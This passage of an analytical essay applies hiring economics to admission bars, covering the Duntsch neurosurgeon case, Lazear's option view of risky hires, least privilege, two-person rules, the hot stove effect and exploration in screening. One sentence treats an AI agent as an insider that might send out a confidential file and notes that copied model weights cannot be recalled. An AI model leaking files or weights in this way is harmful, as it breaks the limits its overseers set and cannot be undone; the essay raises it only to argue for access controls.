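In such a role, the bar can be too high for almost any applicant. If a bad hire loses $100 million and a good one is worth $50,000 more than continuing the search, the bar is 0.9995. Even if 999 of every 1,000 applicants are good, the average applicant falls short. The organisation needs either an extremely good screen or a way to limit what one person can lose. If it caps the loss at $1 million, the bar drops to about 0.95, and the average applicant from the same pool clears it easily.

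An organisation can't reliably learn about these losses from its own experience. If each hire has a 0.1% chance of causing one, a firm that makes 200 hires has an 82% chance of never having one. Its records will then show only bad hires that cost a few thousand dollars each, which is little help in estimating how much the next one could cost.

The same rarity makes the argument easy to abuse. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of a $100 million loss from a 0.01% chance, yet the expected loss is $100,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second. Someone who wants to reject a candidate can always imagine a disaster big enough to justify it. Rare, very large gains also belong in the calculation. A 0.1% chance that a new engineer invents a product worth $100 million offsets an equally likely loss of the same size. Large losses therefore outweigh large gains mainly in roles where an employee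 can do great damage but has little chance of producing a comparable gain, such as guarding a vault, approving payments or maintaining a safety system.

### Harm without intent

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the insider intends harm. But a malicious insider can choose the most damaging moment and hide what they have done, while an incompetent one makes mistakes at unplanned moments, often in front of colleagues. A malicious insider will therefore usually do more damage with the same access, but incompetence may be much more common. Suppose that one hire in 1,000 steals $1 million and one in 50 makes mistakes that cost $50,000. Each kind then costs an average of $1,000 per hire, so a background check that stopped every thief would remove only half of the expected loss.

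Felps and colleagues left out people who try hard but lack ability, because co-workers tend to sympathise with them and make up for their mistakes. They thought the harm such people do is probably additive, like that of the weak member in the table's last column. This is plausible for a slow typist in a friendly office, but much less so when one person controls a dangerous task and refuses help.

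According to ProPublica's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal*, the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch operated on 37 patients in about two years in the Dallas area, and 33 of them were injured during or after surgery. Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano let him operate from 2011 and gave him a $600,000 advance. His former supervisors in Tennessee had recommended him warmly, though one was a family friend who had invested in his company. Prosecutors later collected records of his training and found fewer than 100 operations, while a trainee neurosurgeon normally does about 1,000.

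Some colleagues saw the danger almost immediately. Justice Lang's majority opinion in Duntsch's appeal, *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas* (2018), recounts the testimony of a vascular surgeon who assisted him on December 30, 2011. The surgeon physically stopped the operation because of the bleeding, told Duntsch that he was dangerous, and cancelled three more operations with him. ProPublica reports that on January 11 another surgeon offered to take over an operation on a different patient, but Duntsch insisted that he knew what he was doing.

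In February 2012 Duntsch operated on an old school friend, who woke up unable to move his arms or legs. Baylor's peer review committee heard about the case at once, asked Duntsch not to schedule surgery for two weeks, and sent him for a drug test, which was negative. The hospital then let him return before an outside review of the operation had finished, on the understanding that he would do only minor procedures. His next patient, a 55-year-old schoolteacher, bled to death after a common back operation that kills fewer than one patient in 10,000.

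Baylor's executive committee found Duntsch at fault in both cases, and the hospital told him he would not operate there again. But it let him resign in April, with a letter that mentioned no problems. ProPublica reports that Baylor did not have to report him to the national database hospitals use to check doctors, because he had left voluntarily and his leave had lasted less than 31 days.

Dallas Medical Center gave him temporary privileges in July, before it had finished checking his references. Its chief executive testified that the surgeon had blamed "political reasons" for leaving Baylor and admitted to one complication, and that Baylor had reported no issues. On July 24 he operated on a woman who had a stroke and later died. The next morning, while she was unresponsive, he began an elective operation on another patient, Mary Efurd. He cut through a nerve root, drove a screw into the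 sac around her spinal nerves and left an implant in the muscle beside her spine.

The hospital stopped him from operating within days. Its chief of surgery testified that it revoked his privileges, but ProPublica reports that it allowed him to resign and did not notify the database. Baylor told Dallas Medical Center that his care of two patients had fallen below standard in a letter dated August 31, five weeks after Efurd's operation. Methodist hospital in McKinney had already refused him because of his record at Baylor, so it was possible for a hospital to learn of that record. Two more institutions let him operate before the Texas Medical Board suspended his licence in June 2013.

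The hospitals had reasons to set too low a bar. A neurosurgeon brings a hospital an average of $2.4 million a year in revenue, according to an industry estimate that ProPublica cites, while patients bear most of the harm from a bad one. Texas law limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000 in most malpractice cases, and several of Duntsch's patients struggled to find a lawyer. An institution that counts only its own losses will underestimate L. Letting a dangerous surgeon leave quietly also spares a hospital a possible lawsuit and passes the risk to the next hospital's patients.

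### Incompetent or knowing?

In 2017 a jury convicted Duntsch of intentionally or knowingly causing serious bodily injury to Efurd and sentenced him to life in prison. Under Texas law, he acted knowingly if he was aware that his conduct was reasonably certain to cause such an injury. The prosecution argued that any neurosurgeon would have known this, that his earlier patients' injuries had shown him what he was likely to do, and that staff had warned him during the operation. Several people in the room testified that they had told him the hardware was in the wrong place, and X-rays confirmed that it was. Jurors also saw an email in which he wrote of becoming a "cold blooded killer", although its recipient testified that she did not take it to mean he wanted to kill people.

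The defence answered that Duntsch was simply a bad surgeon. A neurosurgeon who testified for him said that a poorly trained and inexperienced surgeon could make all of these errors, and that a doctor who wanted to hurt patients could find less obvious ways. Efurd's operation was also chaotic, and the dying patient upstairs distracted Duntsch.

The appeal court upheld the conviction in December 2018, but one of its three judges, Schenck (2018), dissented in *Christopher Daniel Duntsch v. The State of Texas*. He argued that the evidence proved incompetence and overconfidence, rather than knowledge that the next patient would be harmed. The jury had heard about five earlier patients with serious injuries but never learned how many operations Duntsch had done. According to the prosecution's pretrial papers, he had done 22 before Efurd's. Schenck thought five bad outcomes in 22 was a terrible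 record, but not one that would make anyone reasonably certain of harming the next patient. He would have convicted Duntsch of a lesser offence because Duntsch should have known the risk.

Even the prosecutors did not start with a theory of deliberate harm. In their account for the Texas prosecutors' association (TDCAA, 2017), they say they believed they could prove recklessness but that intent to kill would be hard to prove. They chose the charge of injuring an elderly person partly because it let the jury decide among several mental states.

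Schenck's argument about the earlier operations is persuasive, but the warnings during the surgery are harder to explain away. When everyone around a surgeon tells him that a screw is in the wrong place, he has been warned about that particular patient, whatever he believes about his general skill. Duntsch may still have been confident enough to think they were all wrong. He told the X-ray technician that he could see for himself where the implant was.

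A hospital deciding whether to let him operate did not need to know whether he was malicious, reckless or deluded, because his patients would have suffered the same injuries in each case. Five serious injuries in 22 operations is a rate of 23%, which is far too high for any hospital to accept, even though it is too low to prove that he knew he would hurt Efurd. The hospitals would have learned little about that risk by checking for criminal convictions or disloyalty, but they would have discovered it before the first patient if they had counted the operations he had done in training.

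## Whether a bad admission can be undone

Dallas Medical Center stopped Duntsch from operating within days of his two operations there, but it could not repair Efurd's nerves or bring back the other patient, who had died. Dismissal is a much better remedy in most jobs. A shop that hires a rude cashier loses some wages and a few customers before replacing the cashier. Whether an organisation can undo a bad admission has a large effect on how high its bar for admission should be.

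### Splitting the loss

L has three parts. T is the loss during the trial period, which includes wages, ordinary mistakes and the delay in finding someone better. F is the cost of dismissal, such as severance pay and lawyers. The third part is λD, where λ is the chance that a bad candidate does damage that nobody can repair, and D is the size of that damage. So

L = T + F + λD.

Suppose that G is $250,000 and that T and F together come to $50,000. The bar then depends on the unrecoverable damage as follows.

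| Unrecoverable damage by a bad candidate | λD | L | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | 0.17 |
| 1% chance of losing $100 million | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | 0.81 |
| 1% chance of losing $1 million | $10,000 | $60,000 | 0.19 |

An organisation in the first row should try out a candidate who is much more likely to be bad than good. In the second row, the same candidate falls far short of the standard for admission. In the third row, the organisation can restrict a newcomer's access so that the worst loss is $1 million, which makes the candidate once again worth trying, though no more trustworthy.

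Spolsky's main evidence that bad hires are hard to undo is that firing someone takes months, which affects T and F. If slow dismissal quadruples their total to $200,000 and there is no unrecoverable damage, the bar rises only to 0.44, so he would still be wrong to reject a candidate with an even chance of being good. But if G were only $50,000, the bar would be 0.80, so slow dismissal alone can justify strictness when a good hire adds little.

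### The case for the uncertain candidate

In *Hiring Risky Workers* (1998), the economist Edward Lazear argued that firms sometimes have a reason to prefer candidates they are unsure about. He compared such a hire to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at a fixed price. An option is worth more when the market price varies a lot, because the holder can buy after a rise and walk away after a fall. A firm can likewise keep the workers who turn out well and dismiss the others, so a candidate whose output is hard to predict can be worth more than a steady one with the same average output.

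*Sorting & Investing in Employees*, the opening section of a textbook on personnel economics, gives the example of a London investment bank that has to choose between two candidates, Gupta and Svensen. Gupta will reliably produce £200,000 of value a year. Svensen has a strong record but little relevant experience, and is equally likely to produce £500,000 a year or lose the bank £100,000 a year, so her average is also £200,000. Either would cost £100,000 a year in salary and could stay for ten years.

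Gupta earns the bank a profit of £100,000 a year, or £1 million in total. If Svensen is a star, she earns it £400,000 a year, or £4 million. If she is a disaster, the bank finds out after one year and dismisses her, having lost £200,000 including her salary. Her expected profit is

½ × £4,000,000 − ½ × £200,000 = £1,900,000,

which is almost twice Gupta's.

The textbook leaves Svensen's post empty after her dismissal, which understates the case for trying her. If the bank then hired someone like Gupta for the remaining nine years, it would earn £900,000 from the replacement, and the expected profit from trying Svensen first would be £2.35 million. Compared with hiring Gupta straight away, G is £3 million and L is only £300,000. The bank should choose Svensen if she has more than a 9% chance of being a star.

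The result depends on how soon the bank finds out that Svensen is a disaster. Each further year with a disastrous Svensen costs £200,000, and in the textbook's version her advantage over Gupta disappears if the evaluation takes all ten years. The result also depends on how much damage she could do. In the textbook's example, she would still be the better choice if a disaster destroyed £1 million of value before the bank dismissed her. But if she were a trader, and a disastrous Svensen had a 5% chance of losing £100 million in her first year, the expected loss in the bad case would rise by £5 million. Hiring her would then lose money on average, even with Gupta available to replace her.

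The textbook also gives a counterargument. Other banks may notice that Svensen is a star and offer her up to £500,000 a year. Her employer must match these offers or lose her, so it gains nothing from her success after the first year but bears the whole cost if she fails. If rivals bid for Gupta in the same way, each candidate is worth an average of £100,000 to the bank, all of it earned in the first year, and the bank no longer has a reason to prefer Svensen.

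The bank can still profit if rivals cannot tell how much Svensen contributes to her team, or if she is more productive there than elsewhere. Lazear's theory requires some form of both advantages. The first employer must have private information or workers who find it hard to change jobs, and part of the uncertainty must be about how well the worker suits that firm. Otherwise G is small, and being able to dismiss a bad hire cheaply is not enough to make the risk worthwhile.

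According to the textbook, managers who hear this example usually reject its conclusion and say they would hire more cautiously. The textbook suggests that they expect criticism for a bad hire, and that a firm could respond by not punishing such mistakes. A manager who expects criticism can have a personal L much larger than the firm's.

### Do employers behave this way?

Professional baseball provides a fairly direct test. *The Upside Potential of Hiring Risky Workers* (Bollinger and Hotchkiss, 2003) examined the salaries of American major-league players, other than pitchers, from 1987 to 1993. League rules tied players to one club in their early years, so a club could benefit from a star before rivals could bid for him. Among players with two to five seasons' experience, those whose season-to-season variability in performance was one standard deviation above average earned 7% more than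 equally good but steadier players. The premium was 8.6% for those who had never changed clubs.

Bollinger and Hotchkiss found no statistically significant premium among players who had served long enough to negotiate with any club. This fits Lazear's condition that the employer must have some advantage over its rivals. But the estimate for these players was also positive, and the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Baseball is also an unusually safe place to gamble on people. An erratic hitter can lose his club some games but can do little permanent damage, and the clubs pay for minor-league teams where they can watch players first.

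Employers of business school graduates look more cautious. In *Exploration for Human Capital*, Kuhnen and Oyer (2016) studied 30,783 applications from 1,482 students at a leading American school to 383 firms. They compared students who had worked in a firm's narrow industry with students who had not, assuming that firms know less about how well newcomers will suit the work. About 7.8% of applications from students with that experience led to an offer, against 4.4% from those who had never worked even in the broader industry. Overall, the experienced group had 1.71 times the odds of an offer.

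This does not refute Lazear, because experienced students were probably better on average as well as more predictable. People who have tried banking and disliked it seldom apply to another bank. A firm that preferred experienced students might be choosing them for their higher expected output rather than their predictability.

The comparison between internships and permanent jobs is more informative. A firm disappointed by an intern can decline to make a permanent offer at the end of the summer. Experience multiplied the odds of an offer by 1.66 for internships and by 2.38 for full-time jobs. Firms were therefore more willing to take candidates without experience when they could easily let them go, as the formula for the bar implies. They also used what they learned during the internships, making full-time offers to about 63% of interns with experience in the firm's narrowly defined industry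 and 40% of the others.

Kuhnen and Oyer also found that prestigious firms, which have plenty of applicants, cared less about experience. It multiplied the odds of an offer by 1.57 at those firms and by 2.58 elsewhere. This can be reconciled with the earlier result that a large pool of applicants raises the standard for hiring, because that calculation assumed that a firm that made a bad hire lost the whole value of continuing its search. A firm that can dismiss people quickly only postpones the search, and if it has many applicants it can soon fill the post again. Kuhnen and Oyer mention another possible explanation, that prestigious firms attract such able students that experience matters less.

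### Admitting many and keeping few

Schools may have even more reason to try people out, because they find it so hard to predict who will teach well. Staiger and Rockoff give an example in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (2010). Los Angeles had been hiring 1,200 to 1,400 elementary teachers a year, but in 1997, when California was paying school districts to reduce class sizes, it hired 3,335. The 1997 recruits raised their pupils' test scores as much as the teachers hired just before them did. If the district had been good at choosing the best applicants, the extra teachers should have been worse.

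Staiger and Rockoff therefore model a school that cannot tell applicants apart but can observe how much the scores of each teacher's pupils improve. After one year, the head must either dismiss the teacher or grant a permanent post. The model assumes that new teachers are less effective than experienced ones, which is the main drawback of replacing people. It also treats annual results as a very unreliable measure of performance, because only 40% of the variation in them reflects lasting differences between teachers.

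In the simulations, the school does best by dismissing about 80% of new teachers after their first year. The best dismissal rate is still above 75% if new teachers' disadvantage doubles, and above 70% if the measure is only half as reliable. If the head can take up to four years to decide about each teacher, average results improve a little, but the head still dismisses two-thirds of recruits after the first year. Forcing every school to wait longer makes results worse, because weak teachers stay in the classroom.

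Schools following this policy would still dismiss many good teachers, including about 60% of those who are truly one standard deviation better than average, given a measure this noisy and normally distributed scores. Staiger and Rockoff accept such losses because an ineffective teacher who gets a permanent post may stay for decades, while a school that dismisses a good one can soon try someone else. This is Spolsky's argument applied at a later stage. A school can set a low bar for hiring but needs a high one for tenure, because it can't easily reverse tenure.

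No school system tested this policy as a whole, and the simulations leave out some likely reactions. Good graduates might avoid a career with an 80% chance of dismissal after a year. Staiger and Rockoff think higher pay could solve this, and calculate that even doubling salaries would cost less than the gain in pupils' future earnings. Dismissed teachers might also move to other schools, often ones with poorer pupils, which educators call "the dance of the lemons". Patients suffered in a similar way when Duntsch moved between hospitals.

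The model also measures teachers only by test scores. It counts what a class loses in a year with a weak teacher, which the class may never fully recover, but not the small chance that a teacher abuses a child. A trial year is a reasonable way to find out whether someone can teach, but not whether they are safe with children, so schools can be lenient about uncertain teaching ability and very strict in background checks without contradicting themselves.

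### When it is better to wait

A separate branch of economics deals with irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is uncertain. A society that preserves the land can develop it later, but it cannot undo development if the wilderness turns out to be valuable. Preservation therefore has extra value, even for someone indifferent to risk, because it leaves time to learn more.

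Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. It is a kind of option value, which is the extra worth of a choice that can be revised as people learn more. The OECD says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Waiting a year does not improve the decision if nobody will know more by then.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke derives a related rule for an investor who can commit to a project now or wait for more information. A project that is profitable on average may still be worth postponing. The investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

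Suppose a firm is about to tell a new engineer the secret formula on which its business depends. It is 95% sure that the engineer is trustworthy, G is $250,000 and L is $1,050,000. Telling the engineer today is worth $185,000 on average, and 95% is well above the bar of 81%. Now suppose that waiting a month would cost $10,000 and reveal for certain whether the engineer is trustworthy. The firm should wait, because it would spend $10,000 to avoid an expected loss of $52,500 (5% of $1,050,000), raising the expected value to $227,500.

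G does not appear in this comparison, so if the cost of delay stayed at $10,000, the firm should wait a month even if G were $10 million. Economists call this the "bad news principle" because only the possible bad news affects the decision to wait. Good news would only confirm a commitment the investor was ready to make anyway. Bernanke shows that making both the best and the worst outcomes more extreme can raise a project's expected return and still give the investor a reason to postpone it. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, a later analysis, likewise finds that changes confined to sufficiently high profits need not affect the point at which firms invest.

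In hiring, the principle is less one-sided than its name suggests, because a larger G usually raises the cost of delay. An engineer who would be worth $10 million is probably also expensive to keep idle for a month. Bernanke's rule also favors waiting only if the firm will learn something in the meantime, and it learns hardly anything about an engineer's honesty while they sit at home for a month.

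Bernanke and Lazear both use the theory of options, but by Bernanke's reasoning the firm should hold back, and by Lazear's it should go ahead. Lazear's employer can undo a hire and learns about workers by employing them, while Bernanke's investor can't undo the project and learns while waiting. A hospital with a new surgeon is in a harder position than either, because it learns most about the surgeon's skill from real operations but can't undo a death. It needs a way to learn from the surgeon's work without risking a patient's life.

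### Limiting what an insider can damage

Dismissal ends an insider's access, but it cannot restore a deleted customer database that nobody backed up or make an engineer forget a formula. Similarly, a company that revokes an AI agent's credentials cannot take back a confidential file the agent has already sent out, and a developer cannot withdraw a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, after others have copied them.

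Whether damage is recoverable often depends on what the organisation did beforehand. Deleting a database is a catastrophe for a firm without a backup, but a firm with a good one can restore the data in an afternoon. A bank that holds large transfers for a day can cancel a fraudulent one. Such precautions reduce D without requiring anyone to judge the insider's character.

Probation is the most familiar precaution, but by itself it mainly reduces T and F, by making it easier to dismiss someone early. An accountant who can empty the company's bank account on the first day is as dangerous on probation as afterwards, so the organisation also has to restrict what newcomers can do.

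The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general principle of least privilege in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should have only the access their task requires. A payroll clerk might be able to see salaries but not change the account numbers they are paid into. The rule limits both what a thief can steal and what an honest clerk can ruin by accident.

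An organisation can then increase access in stages as it learns more about the person. In the example at the start of this section, restricting access reduced the worst loss from $100 million to $1 million. Suppose the restrictions also make a good worker less useful, so G falls from $250,000 to $200,000. The bar for restricted access is then 0.23. Moving someone to full access gains another $50,000 if they are good and adds $990,000 to the expected loss if they are bad, so the bar for that step is 0.95.

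Without staged access, the organisation would require every candidate to have at least an 81% chance of being good. It would reject a candidate with a 50% chance and give full access to one with a 90% chance. With staged access, both can start work under restrictions, and the organisation can extend either one's access if their chance of being good rises above 95%. Most of Spolsky's maybes would belong in the restricted group, provided the firm can find useful work that they can do with limited access.

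A two-person rule requires a second person to take part in any especially dangerous action, such as making a large payment or deleting the backups. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a similar safeguard for computers and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which needs two keys. The rule mainly reduces λ, the chance of a disaster, rather than its size. If one employee in 100 would steal if they could do it alone, the chance that two independently chosen employees are both willing is one in 10,000. The protection is much weaker if the two choose each other, or if the second person signs without looking. A colleague who checks only one payment in ten will miss 90% of the mistakes.

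### What these controls cost and miss

All of these controls slow people down. An engineer who lacks permission to restart a server at night has to wake someone who has it, and a surgeon cannot wait for a second signature while a patient bleeds. Somebody also has to work out what access each task requires and remove it when the task ends. Staff who find the rules tiresome may share passwords, which removes most of the protection.

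The less certain an organisation is about a person, the more inconvenience is worth accepting. If restrictions cap the loss at $1 million in the $100 million example, they are worthwhile for a person with a 90% chance of being good even if they reduce a good worker's value by up to $110,000 (44% of G). For a person with a 99% chance, they are worthwhile only if they reduce that value by less than about $10,000. A firm that keeps long-trusted employees under the same restrictions as newcomers may therefore lose more value from their work than it saves in prevented losses.

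Restrictions also have to exclude the tasks that can do lasting harm, and those can be hard to identify. Baylor limited Duntsch to minor procedures, but this did not protect his next patient, because an operation that is routine for a competent surgeon was unsafe when he performed it. In a truly low-stakes trial, he would have operated beside an experienced surgeon who could take over, as trainees do.

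Even a well-designed trial may reveal little about what someone will do with full access. A person who plans to steal $100 million has no reason to steal $50 while on probation, and someone who has been honest so far may never have faced a large temptation. Small tasks may also fail to test the skill or judgement that larger ones need.

Suppose 100 people work under the restrictions, of whom 95 are good and five are bad. Giving them all full access would bring an extra $4.75 million from the good ones but add $4.95 million to the expected loss from the bad ones, so the organisation should keep the restrictions. Now suppose that, on average, half of the bad ones are careless and the rest are patient thieves, and that only the thieves could cause the $100 million loss. A trial that catches all the careless people and none of the thieves raises the share of good people from 95% to 97.4%. Full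 access would still bring an extra $4.75 million and add $4.95 million to the expected loss, because the trial removed only people who could not have caused the $100 million loss. The remaining bad people are twice as dangerous on average, so the share of good people needed to justify full access rises from about 95% to just above 97.4%. The organisation would do better to keep the cap on losses, which limits what the thieves can take even though the trial did not find them.

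## What it costs to reject good candidates

Unlike an employee on probation, a rejected candidate has no chance to prove their worth. Spolsky's third premise is that wrongful rejections do little harm and that the organisation can correct them. When an organisation wrongly rejects a candidate, it forgoes G, the candidate goes without the job, and if nobody else hires the candidate, society loses what they would have produced. Only G affects the organisation's bar, so an employer can set its bar correctly for itself and still reject too many people from society's point of view.

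### Losses the organisation does not see

Employers occasionally learn that they rejected a good candidate. On Coding Horror, Atwood quotes the developer Trek Glowacki, who followed the careers of candidates his last company had interviewed and rejected, and concluded that the company had almost always been wrong. Atwood also mentions Chris Wanstrath, who was turned down for an engineering job at Yahoo before he cofounded GitHub, the site where programmers share code. These stories show that mistaken rejections happen, but not how often, because few people tell stories about rejected candidates who went on to do ordinary work. Yahoo also didn't necessarily lose GitHub by rejecting Wanstrath, since he might never have started it as a Yahoo employee.

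An employer would have to admit some of the applicants it normally rejects to learn how many of them are good. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes this problem at a large American company that rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs. The company knew how the other 5% had done in interviews, but it had no interview results for the people it had rejected.

A firm can phone a wrongly rejected candidate a year later and offer them the job, whereas a hospital cannot bring back a patient who has died. But the firm will only phone if it learns that it made a mistake, which seldom happens with rejected candidates. Firms may therefore correct many of their bad hires and very few of their wrongful rejections, even though a rejection is often easier to reverse.

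### The hot stove effect

The same problem distorts what employers believe about whole groups of candidates. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called it the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too.

Suppose a firm hires a few graduates from several universities, then recruits more from those whose graduates did well. By luck, some universities will look better than they are and others worse. The firm keeps hiring from the overrated ones, and the new hires' ordinary results correct its opinion. It hires few or no graduates from the underrated ones, so it gets little evidence that could raise its opinion of them.

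Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this can happen even if the firm doesn't avoid an option completely. One of his examples can be adapted to hiring. The firm first hires two graduates of a university whose graduates are exactly average (a score of 0). If they do better than average, the firm hires ten more, and if they do worse, it hires only one more.

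If the first two hires average +1, their scores add up to 2, the next ten add nothing on average, and the firm's final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, their scores add up to −2, the one further hire adds nothing on average, and the estimate is −2/3, or about −0.67. The two starts are equally likely, but the bad one leaves a much larger error. When individual scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average final estimate is −0.14, and about 59% of firms underrate the university.

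Each of these firms correctly averages the results it has seen. A more sophisticated firm would use Bayes' rule and give less weight to small samples. Denrell shows that the estimates of such firms are correct on average, but that more than half still end up below that average.

Underestimating a group of applicants can lose a firm far more than overestimating it, because a firm that rejects the whole group never sees how they would have performed. Suppose that L equals G, so the bar is 0.50, and that 70% of self-taught applicants are good. A firm that believes only 40% are good will reject them all, forgoing 4G for every ten it turns away (7G minus 3L). Now suppose that only 40% are good and the firm believes 70% are. It loses 2G on the first ten it hires, notices that six of them have failed, and stops. This approach is too risky for a firm that one bad hire could ruin, but in most jobs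 the firm would lose far less this way than through years of needless rejections.

Denrell and March point out that protecting against the effect has a drawback. An organisation that reacts more slowly to bad results, or remembers them less reliably, will give underrated options more chances, but it will also persist longer with options that really are poor.

There is evidence of the effect in real hiring. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) used a large American retailer's records to track how managers hired workers of different races. When a manager's early Black hires happened to turn out badly, the manager hired substantially fewer Black workers afterwards, and the decline persisted. In *Experience-Based Discrimination*, Lepage (2024) found support for the same mechanism in an experimental labour market. Employers who underrated a group hired fewer of its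 members than employers who overrated it, and were less likely to correct their mistake.

Whether such errors last also depends on whether employers mostly notice failures or successes in a job. *Early-Career Discrimination* (Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici, 2023) compares the two cases. An employer who watches for failures keeps a favoured worker as long as nothing goes wrong, so an equally able rival may never get a chance. An employer who is waiting for a success eventually gives up on the favoured worker and tries the rival. In the model, a little early discrimination grows into a substantial gap in lifetime earnings when employers watch for failures, but corrects itself when they wait for successes. Guards and payments clerks are judged mostly by their failures. A high bar is often justified in such jobs, but an employer who sets one may still misjudge for decades who deserves to pass it.

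### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li and colleagues tested a possible remedy on 88,666 applications that the company received between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. The standard algorithm learned from past interviews and chose the applicants who seemed most likely to be hired. The exploring algorithm started from the same prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty, which was larger for applicants unlike those in its data.

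For example, suppose one applicant has an estimated 30% chance of success, give or take 5 points, and another has an estimated 25% chance, give or take 20. The standard algorithm ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring algorithm compares the top ends of the ranges, 35% and 45%, and picks the second. If that applicant does badly, the range for similar applicants narrows and their bonus shrinks. If the applicant does well, the company has found a kind of candidate it had been overlooking.

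| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees who would be hired | Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms found far more people the company wanted than its recruiters did. The standard one chose fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants to interview as the recruiters did, while the exploring one chose more than twice as many. But the exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard one, because it used some interviews to learn. A company makes up that loss only if what it learns improves its later choices. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the exploring algorithm was better at detecting changes in applicant quality over time.

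The figures for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the people they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who were. This would overstate the algorithms' performance if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons that the data did not record. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing the applicants each recruiter let through. If recruiters could recognise weak applicants, the few whom a strict recruiter let through should have done better in interviews. They did no better than the lenient recruiters' choices, so the extra strictness turned people away without improving the group that remained.

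"Success" here means that the company offered the applicant a job after interviews and the applicant accepted, not that the applicant did the job well. The few performance ratings that Li and colleagues could obtain don't suggest that recruiters were passing over likely hires to get better workers. Applicants whom recruiters tended to favour were, if anything, less likely to receive a top rating, but this comparison covers only 180 people, all of whom had passed the interviews.

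The study concerns interviews rather than jobs, which makes exploration much easier to justify. Interviewing a bad candidate wastes a few hours of staff time, so L is tiny at that stage. An organisation can therefore explore widely when choosing whom to interview and still apply a high bar when choosing whom to admit. It could also measure its wrongful rejections. If the company had interviewed a random 1% of the people it turned down, it would have added about 840 interviews to its roughly 4,800. That is a noticeable increase, but it would have shown whether the rejected applicants were really worse.

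### Will a good candidate find another job?

Spolsky thinks a good candidate will get plenty of other offers. This is plausible if employers make independent mistakes and are not too strict. On the weak screen in the earlier example, with L equal to G, each employer rejects 31% of good candidates, so about 0.3% of good candidates would have no offer after five applications. But if L is 10G and every employer sets its cut-off accordingly, each accepts 3.6% of good candidates, and 48% would have no offer after 20 applications. His advice therefore does candidates the least harm when few other employers follow it.

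Applying elsewhere doesn't help a candidate when employers all make the same mistake. If they all use the same screening software, and it gives each candidate the same score every time, the 31% of good candidates who fail with one employer will fail with all of them. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, worked with one hiring analytics firm, HireVue. Customers of one firm don't necessarily use the same test or cut-off, so this figure shows only that monoculture is possible. A single employer that screened differently could benefit by finding good people whom its rivals had all turned down.

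Employers can repeat each other's mistakes without any software. For example, if they all reject candidates who have no experience, each rejection leaves the candidate just as inexperienced for the next employer. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested how much this matters on oDesk, an online marketplace for remote freelance work. She advertised small data-entry jobs and received applications from 3,767 people who asked for $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random, gave each up to ten hours of work, and posted a public rating of their performance.

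Most of the applicants Pallais hired had never had a job on oDesk. Of the inexperienced workers she did not hire, only 12% found any job on the site in the next two months, and average earnings for the whole group were $10. Of those she hired and gave an ordinary rating, 30% found further work, and average earnings were $27. Because she chose whom to hire at random, the two groups were equally able on average. So at least 18 in every 100 inexperienced workers were people employers would hire only after someone else had tried them. Some of them may have found work outside oDesk, which Pallais could not observe.

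Spolsky's assumption fits experienced workers better. Among those Pallais did not hire, 55% found work on oDesk anyway, and a job with an ordinary rating made no significant difference. But when Pallais added a comment on speed, accuracy and punctuality for workers who had done well overall, the share of experienced workers who found further work rose from 53% to 69%, and their average earnings from $101 to $187. Even these workers had been missing out on work because employers couldn't see how good they were.

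### Why employers leave the testing to others

Each employer on oDesk may have been right to avoid beginners, even though employers and workers together would have gained if someone had tried them. About 18% of the workers Pallais tried to hire did no work at all, and of those who returned their data, 30% had entered more than a third of the cells incorrectly. An employer who hires a beginner takes that risk, but if the beginner turns out to be good, the rating is public and every other employer can make an offer. A bank that discovers a star has the same problem, because it then has to outbid its rivals for her.

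Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) report in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* that few beginners try to compensate employers by working for less at first. In their survey, workers thought employers would take a low price as a sign of low quality, and many were unsure of their own ability.

Pallais also tested whether her hires had merely taken work from other people. The workers she hired did about 1,010 more hours of work a week afterwards, and employment across the site rose by about 950 hours a week, so they displaced few others. Even on conservative assumptions, the gains to workers and employers over six months exceeded the costs of the experiment by more than $2,700, although the data the workers had entered was worthless. This estimate is less secure than the comparison of individual workers because it assumes that types of work affected heavily and lightly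 by the experiment would otherwise have followed similar trends.

Rejecting a good candidate can therefore cost an employer little even when such rejections cost the labour market a lot. Pallais suggests subsidies for first jobs and a trustworthy public test, either of which could reduce the loss without asking employers to act against their own interests. Neither would help much with jobs in which one bad hire can do enormous damage, because a subsidy of a few hundred dollars does not make up for a small chance of losing millions.

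### Candidates whom the screen measures badly

A high bar rejects a larger share of good candidates from groups that the screen measures less accurately. In the earlier example, interviewers had the better screen for people from their own culture and the weak screen for everyone else. The table compares the results at that high bar and at a lower one, assuming half the candidates in each group are good.

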